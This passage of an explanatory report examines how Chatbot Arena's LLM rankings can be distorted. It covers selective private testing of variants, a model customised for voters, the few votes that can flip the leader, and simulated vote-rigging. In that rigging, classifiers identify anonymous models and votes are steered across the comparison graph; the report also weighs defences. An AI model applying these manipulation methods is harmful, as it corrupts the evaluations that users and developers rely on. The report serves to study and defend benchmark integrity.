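Both figures depend on how much the versions really differ. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per version, sampling error has a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so that of the true strengths must be about 26. Fresh votes would therefore remove only about 3 of the 50 points, because the rest of the gain reflects real differences between versions. The 100-point gain for ten versions would require a standard deviation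 of about 65 points.

In a live experiment, the team also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The 95% margin on that gap is about 30 points, so a 17-point difference is consistent with chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margin on that 38-point gap is about 34 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 72 points. A standard deviation of 26 points is plausible on this evidence, but one pair of models is far too few to confirm it.

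### Votes, data and removals

Developers also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Private variants add to a developer's share. When the team ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

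Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the most frequent model from Reka, a smaller company. Luck can't explain a tenfold difference, but these figures exaggerate the typical gap. Each is the highest daily share from samples of 100 to 200 battles, and a developer with more models has more chances of an unusually high count.

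By spring 2025, Arena had officially retired 47 models, and 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. The team counts 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary models as officially or silently retired. These differences are modest and aren't adjusted for the models' age. The larger problem is that most models no longer had new battles against current rivals, while the mix of prompts kept changing.

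To test whether Arena data helps developers, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on different data mixtures. It then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
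| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's "112%" gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 200 Elo points. The increase is much too large to be chance, and the lack of gain on MMLU suggests that the model mainly learned to do well on Arena-style prompts. Part of the advantage may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

### Arena's reply, point by point

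Arena rejected several of these findings and mainly disputed the size of the gain from private testing. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argued that the chosen spread of quality determined the simulated result, and that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. It also objected that the simulation didn't use the Bradley-Terry model, but the paper now describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, so this point may concern an earlier draft.

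The two sides largely agree on how much luck inflates the best version's score. Both use a formula in which this excess grows with √(ln N / n), where N is the number of versions and n is the number of votes for each. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Arena's simulation gives about 11 points. The paper's appendix gives 17.7, using an approximation that overestimates the excess, and the exact expected maximum is about 14. They disagree about whether choosing among versions that differ in quality distorts the ranking, which collecting more votes can't resolve.

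Arena was also right that the two scores for identical Aya models had overlapping intervals. The result shows that two honest tests of the same model can give different scores, and this variation is enough for a provider to benefit from testing several entries and publishing only the best score.

The paper claimed that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, counting open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. If the paper's 8.8% and 29.7% are shares of the same total, they add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure, and the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

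Arena denied having an unstated policy, saying it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. The published rules therefore hadn't spelled out the permission that matters most for selective submission.

The published data are not enough to tell whether every developer had equal access. Arena said that anyone could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. The paper lists six from Cohere, at least four of them entered for the paper's own experiments. Checking whether access was equal would require a list of requests, refusals and tests by developer, but Arena has published only a total of more than 300 pre-release tests by May 2025, alongside more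 than 400 public models.

Arena is right to object to the 112% figure, because the experiment used a judge model and didn't measure any gain in human votes. The NeurIPS abstract now names Arena-Hard as the test. But it is still unknown how much the same training would help on the live leaderboard.

On sampling, Arena agreed that it shows the best models more often, and said this improves visitors' experience.

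### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" appeared near the top of Arena's board. The experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters and differed from the version the public could download. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the board and promised to change its policy.

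This is a different failure from lucky selection. Even if Meta had tested only one version and Arena had collected a million votes for it, the score would have been for a model that users couldn't get. New votes help only if they go to the version people can use.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since tightened several rules. The table compares LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 and a later Arena text that was online by late October.

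| | Mid-2025 | 30 April 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on the board | Public models, including labelled third-party services | Public models, or early releases on Arena | Developers' own foundation models, available worldwide, or early releases |
| Votes before listing | Until the rating stabilises | At least 1,000 | At least 1,000 |
| Score from an anonymous test | Normal public testing starts on release | Preliminary until enough fresh votes | Preliminary until enough fresh votes |
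| Minimum time available | Two weeks | 30 days | 30 days |
| Votes released to the public | All votes behind the board, from July 2025 | A fraction of the data | A fraction of the data |
| Data shared with developers of unreleased models | Up to 20% of votes | Conversations, with no stated limit | Conversations, with no stated limit |
| Models drawn more often | Not stated | New and leading models, as examples | Adjustments allowed, no examples |

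The minimum of 1,000 votes excludes the noisiest scores but still allows a margin of error of about 22 points. The preliminary label, which Arena introduced in September 2025, addresses lucky scores. Arena had first promised a label only when a developer tested more than ten variants at once, and only until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule is better because it covers any number of variants, but it doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the test votes still count afterwards.

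Arena lets early releases join the board up to two weeks before their general release. To prevent another case like Maverick, it requires written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the one the developer will release, and it removes the model if the two turn out to differ. The policy doesn't state this condition for models that are tested anonymously and then launched through an ordinary public service, so any difference in those models would have to show up in the fresh votes.

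The April text also let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for public models under test. A developer could use the prompt to make the answers more appealing to voters without changing the model. Arena's later text omits the sentence that let developers choose the prompt, but doesn't forbid them from doing so.

Once a public model's test begins, Arena won't stop it and will publish the score, so a developer can't hide a bad result simply by stopping the test. But a developer may test several private variants, withdraw any of them before its test is complete, and see the results privately. No version of the policy sets a maximum number of variants or commits Arena to publishing how many a developer tested.

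Arena's sampling rules require every battle to include a public model and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and fill up to 40% of all places. Public models are typically equally likely to appear, but Arena allows adjustments and sets no minimum for any one model. Arena says reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. This is true only if every pair of models can meet, and reweighting doesn't correct for a developer choosing among its own versions.

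Arena still reserves a general right to retire models, for example when a model is no longer available, has a newer successor, or has cheaper and strictly better rivals. A public list now records retirements from battle mode, so outsiders can see which models have been removed, but there is no fixed rule from which they could predict the next retirement. Other checks are harder now that Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, because outsiders need all of them to reproduce the ranking and count each model's battles exactly.

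### Developers as paying customers

Some of the companies on the leaderboard now pay Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, more than three times its December level. The money comes from a service that sells AI developers and other companies detailed performance analyses drawn from Arena's community of users.

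Arena decides how much capacity to give private tests, which models to show more often and when to retire them. These decisions can help or hurt a customer, though the report doesn't suggest that customers can buy a better rank. Arena's public policy doesn't specify whether paying customers can test more variants or receive more data. Arena could address this concern by publishing how many private tests and battles each developer gets, and which developers are customers.

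### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on luck | Effect on choosing a really better version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register one version before testing | Removes it | Prevents choosing by Arena score | Developers lose feedback |
| Publish every score | Makes it visible | Makes it visible | Developers may test less |
| Cap variants at three instead of 27 | Cuts it from 22 to 9 points | Reduces the gain | Policing linked companies |
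| Count only fresh votes | Removes it | None | More votes |
| Correct statistically | Removes it on average, if the assumptions hold | None | Needs the hidden scores |
| Guarantee each model a share of battles | Small | None | Visitors see weaker answers |

Registration is the strictest option. A developer would name the version it will release before seeing any Arena votes, as medical researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance. It could choose among versions only with its own tests, not with Arena votes. This would make the competition more equal, but the developer would lose feedback that could improve the released model.

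*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends keeping every tested variant's score on the board permanently. Readers could then see that a leader was the best of 27 variants, though its score would still be too high. Developers might object to publishing failed experiments, and Arena currently lists only models that the public can use. Publishing each variant's score under an anonymous label, alongside the developer's name and the number of variants tested, would reveal less about unreleased products. These variants would also be best left out of the main ranking, because near-copies can change the order of other models.

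The paper also recommends a strict cap on how many versions each developer can test. A cap of ten would still leave 17 of the 22 points gained by luck from testing 27 equally strong versions, because this gain grows slowly with the number of versions. A cap is more effective at limiting how many votes and prompts one developer can collect.

Statistical correction depends on scores that developers keep private. If the true strengths of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, only about 8 points of the winner's lead are due to luck. Subtracting 17 points, the right correction for equally strong versions, would underrate the winner by 9. If all the scores were public, statisticians could estimate the spread in true strength and shrink the winner's lead by the right proportion.

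*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) proposes assessing a claim with an unknown number of hidden variants by calculating the largest number at which the developer's lead over a fixed rival would still be statistically significant. Suppose a model has a standard error of 11 points and its rival's score is known almost exactly. A single entry needs a lead of about 18 points to pass a one-sided 5% test, while the best of 27 independent entries needs about 32.

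The effect of hidden versions depends on how closely their errors are related. On a fixed benchmark, related models tend to miss the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together and extra versions give fewer chances of a lucky score. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examine, 27 related versions are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each version gets its own prompts and votes, so the errors should be closer to independent and hidden versions should matter more.

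Estimating that relationship is difficult even with public models. For five versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmarks that would determine their rank. The smaller benchmark, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the random variation in that average, and the versions agreed less on it. An auditor who used 0.90 would therefore make too small a correction.

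Hidden versions often don't matter, because the published lead is already too small to be statistically significant. Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on fixed tests. In 391 cases, the gap wasn't significant even assuming only one version had been tried. One of the other three gaps was no longer significant once they allowed for three versions.

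Arena could discard all votes from the private test, score the public version using only new votes, and withhold its rank until the score is precise enough, which takes about 4,600 votes for a margin of 10 points. This doesn't require knowing how many versions existed or how they differed. Arena already has the means to do this, as it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards, although it didn't link that change to private testing.

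Guaranteeing each model a minimum share of battles would help correct the unequal supply of votes. If 100 public models are active, an even draw puts each in 2% of battles, because every battle has two places. A minimum of 1% would give every active model at least 1,000 votes per 100,000 battles and leave half the places for new or leading models. If private variants counted towards their developer's total, a company with 27 of them couldn't crowd out a company with a single public model.

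## How few votes can change the order?

A handful of votes can decide which model comes first, even if every developer enters only one model and every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, and the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swapped places.

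### Finding the votes that matter

There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from a set of that size, so nobody can try them all for larger numbers of votes. Huang and colleagues instead estimate each vote's influence, meaning how much the gap between two models would change without it. If a model's opponents are well measured, removing one of its votes changes its log-strength by about

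(p − y) / I,

where p is the model's predicted chance of winning, y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all its battles. Surprising results therefore have the most influence. Removing a loss to an equal opponent counts for 0.5/I, and removing a loss to a model 400 Elo points weaker counts for 0.91/I.

The program removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order changes. Every swap it reports is therefore real, but it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order. The two votes it found in the Chatbot Arena data were losses by a GPT-4 version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A judge model classified both votes as atypical, but that doesn't make them wrong, since any large set of honest votes contains some upsets.

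*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added or reversed votes. The table shows how many changes were enough to put a different competitor first.

| Data | Judge | Results | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Share | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
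| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – | – |
| MT-bench | Model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | – | – |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | 6 | 3 |
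| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 | 46 |

The two studies disagree most on WebDev Arena, where their figures are 18 and 179 votes. These figures are best read as upper limits on the number of votes needed to change the order.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, produced the most robust AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that its questions and expert judges may explain this, but it has only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. Rankings from human votes were not consistently more robust than those from judge models. The percentages can also mislead. By that measure, tennis looks almost as robust as MT-bench, although six matches were enough to change its leader.

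Huang and colleagues conclude that leaderboard ranks are not definitive evidence of differences between models. They recommend running their check before publishing a ranking. They also suggest asking voters how confident they are, using prompts that separate the models better, and improving judgement quality.

### Why a large number of votes doesn't protect a narrow lead

Suppose a model has played n battles against well-measured opponents of equal strength. Removing one of its losses raises its score by about 347/n Elo points. Raising the score by d points therefore requires removing about d × n/347 losses, which is d/347 of the model's votes regardless of n.

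| Lead | Share of the model's votes | With 1,000 votes | With 10,000 votes | With 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6% | 6 | 58 | 580 |
| 10 points | 2.9% | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 50 points | 14% | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text board by 2 points with 27,189 votes. By this rule, removing about 160 of its wins would have moved it out of first place.

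Sampling error is different because chance variations in the votes mostly cancel out. With 10,000 votes, removing 100 at random typically moves the score by about 0.35 points, while removing 100 losses moves it by 3.5, which is a full standard error. A lead can therefore be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is only 0.7 points, and removing 0.2% of the votes could erase it.

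The two-vote result, however, came from a lead that was not statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it changed in 3% of trials. Both figures imply that the lead was less than a tenth of its standard error, so any sensible margin of error would have shown a tie.

Publishing ties helps but doesn't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues repeated the check with ranks based on confidence intervals and found that removing 29 votes let another model join the tie for first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the lower-ranked model's interval to end up entirely above its rival's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but on several datasets, changing no more than 5% of the results was still enough.

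Careless voters can also change the order. Huang and colleagues cite Zhao, Rush and Goyal, who replaced 10% of votes with coin flips and moved two models by up to five places.

### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

A dishonest voter can add new votes without having to find influential ones already in the record. Arena keeps its battles anonymous to prevent this, but a voter may still be able to identify the models. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google, several universities and Chatbot Arena trained programs to recognise which model had written an answer. The programs were right more than 95% of the time for most of the models tested. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) and *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) describe the same weakness on leaderboards for image models.

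The team then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard, using about 1.67 million real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, voted for it, and skipped every battle where the model didn't seem to appear.

| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Battles viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
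| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The team estimated that an attack would cost at most about $440 if Chatbot Arena had no defences, with nearly all of the money going on sample answers to train the recognition programs. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, including bot detection, and in January 2025 its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. That is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful attack might go unnoticed.

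Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can also use battles in which the target doesn't appear. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores jointly, so a vote between two other models can lower a rival or raise a model that the target often beats. They simulated adding 20,000 manipulated votes to about 1.7 million existing ones. Voting only in the target's battles raised it four places on average, while voting in every battle raised it about ten. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. These results assume that the attacker can always identify the models. When the models in half the battles stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places.

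Fleisig and colleagues ran similar simulations on their smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Adding up to 10,000 manipulated votes raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, and some by as many as 20. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as the d/347 rule predicts, so a larger leaderboard is harder to manipulate only because the attacker needs more votes.

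All three studies used stored data, so they don't show how well an attack would work on the live site. Counting places gained also exaggerates the effect where a few points separate many models.

### What the defences achieve

Login and rate limits force an attacker to spread the work over many accounts. The Google-led study gives the total cost as

(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of recognising the models.

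Taking Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would require 206,000 battles, or 2,060 accounts if each account can view 100 battles. At an assumed $1 per account, that adds only about $2,000. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, adds a cost to every action.

The study suggests that rejecting repeated prompts could do much more. It puts the cost of preparing each new prompt at about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' recognition program also worked on prompts it hadn't been trained on, so the real cost could be far lower. Requiring login also has a drawback for the leaderboard, because people may behave differently, or stay away, when they can't vote anonymously.

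Other defences look for unusual voters. In the 2024 test by Chiang and colleagues, a vote that only 10% of earlier voters on the same pair would have cast gets a p-value of about 0.1. Fisher's method combines n such values into

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Five votes with p-values of 0.1 each give a test statistic of 23.0. This is above the 5% threshold of 18.3, so the test would flag the voter. Chiang and colleagues tried their method on 25 abnormal and 25 normal users. With groups that small, a measured detection rate can be off by up to 20 percentage points.

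The 2025 study found that a similar method caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking in such battles. The team then simulated publishing slightly inaccurate scores so that anyone copying them would stand out. Adding more noise made attackers easier to detect but made the published ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues measured how much several defences reduced the attacker's gain:

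- Suspending users who gave the same response in 100 battles in a row cut the gain from the simplest attack by 80%, but an attacker can avoid the rule by varying their responses.
- A test for unusual voting patterns worked well at first. When about a fifth of the attacker's votes were ordinary ones, it caught only 20% of attackers, who kept more than 85% of their gain.
- Discarding votes against any model with a predicted win rate above 70% reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

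The last rule would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points, so for any pair further apart than that, the site would discard every upset and keep every win by the favourite. The fitted gaps would then be far too large.

Any test of voters can flag honest users by mistake. The 2025 study used a 1% error rate, which would flag about 4,800 of 477,322 honest users, so giving flagged users less weight would be safer than banning them. A site could also cap the number of votes it counts from each account. Users in that dataset cast 3.5 votes each on average, so a cap of 20 would leave most people unaffected, while 3,127 false votes would require at least 157 accounts. None of these studies measured the effect of such a cap, and it would do little against a large group of coordinated voters.

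Fleisig and colleagues tested a different weighting that gives more weight to wins by models that do well head to head. It was designed mainly to counter attacks that add copies of other models to the pool. With this weighting, the largest gain from adding ten copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### How the schedule changes an attacker's reach

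Under uniform random pairing among M models, a chosen model appears in 2/M of battles. With 129 models, that is about one battle in 65, which explains why the simulated attacker had to view 206,000 battles to cast 3,127 votes. Limiting how many battles a user may view therefore restricts such an attacker much more than limiting votes alone. Fleisig and colleagues similarly recommend stopping users from viewing many battles without voting.

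Adaptive schedules change these odds. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows the site to show new and leading models more often. The table shows how many battles an attacker would have to view to get 3,127 chances to vote on one model, assuming the attacker always recognizes it.

| How often the model appears | Battles viewed |
|---|---|
| 0.47% (uniform, 427 models) | 668,000 |
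| 2% (uniform, 100 active models) | 156,000 |
| 10% | 31,000 |
| 34% (the highest daily share found in 2025) | 9,200 |

But honest visitors also meet the model more often. If an attacker accounts for 1% of all battles viewed, they can supply about 1% of the model's new votes under any schedule that ignores who is visiting. Showing the model more often mainly lets both the attacker and honest visitors vote on it faster. An attacker gains most when the model is new and has few honest votes. At 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, about 29 false wins against equal opponents would add 10 points. This rise would be hard to notice because it is well within the usual margin of error of 22 points. At 20,000 votes, the same rise would take about 580 false wins.

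Min and colleagues tested part of this question by making the target appear less often than it would under uniform pairing. The table shows the places gained from 20,000 manipulated battles.

| Target's appearances, compared with uniform pairing | Voting only in the target's battles | Voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 |
| 50% | 3 | 8 |
| 30% | 1 | 6 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 |

Showing a model less often therefore protects it from the simpler attack, but not from one that uses the whole comparison graph.

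The effects of other schedules can only be inferred. Pairing models of similar strength would give an attacker more chances to vote against the target's closest rivals, but fewer chances to vote for a big upset, and those votes have more influence. Wang and colleagues argue that Inclusion Arena is harder to manipulate because its users must register and battles appear at random moments in a conversation. Both features would limit how many battles an attacker can reach under any pairing rule.

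Schedules that stop early could be more vulnerable to false votes. In the earlier e-process example, seven votes in a row for one model would end a comparison, so later honest votes could not correct the result. If a ranking uses a tenth as many votes, each false vote also has about ten times as much influence. Weighting votes to correct for each pair's chance of selection makes a false vote on a rarely drawn pair count many times. A minimum chance of selection for every pair would limit that weight.

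A simulation could compare these schedules. Researchers would generate honest votes from a known win matrix, give an attacker the same number of accounts and battles under each schedule, and let the schedule react to the false votes. They would record how many Elo points and places the promoted model gained, for both new and established models. Running the test with and without selection weights, and with and without early stopping, would show which of these features help the attacker. A site could then check the result live by paying testers to promote a secretly chosen model and counting their votes only on a private copy of the leaderboard.
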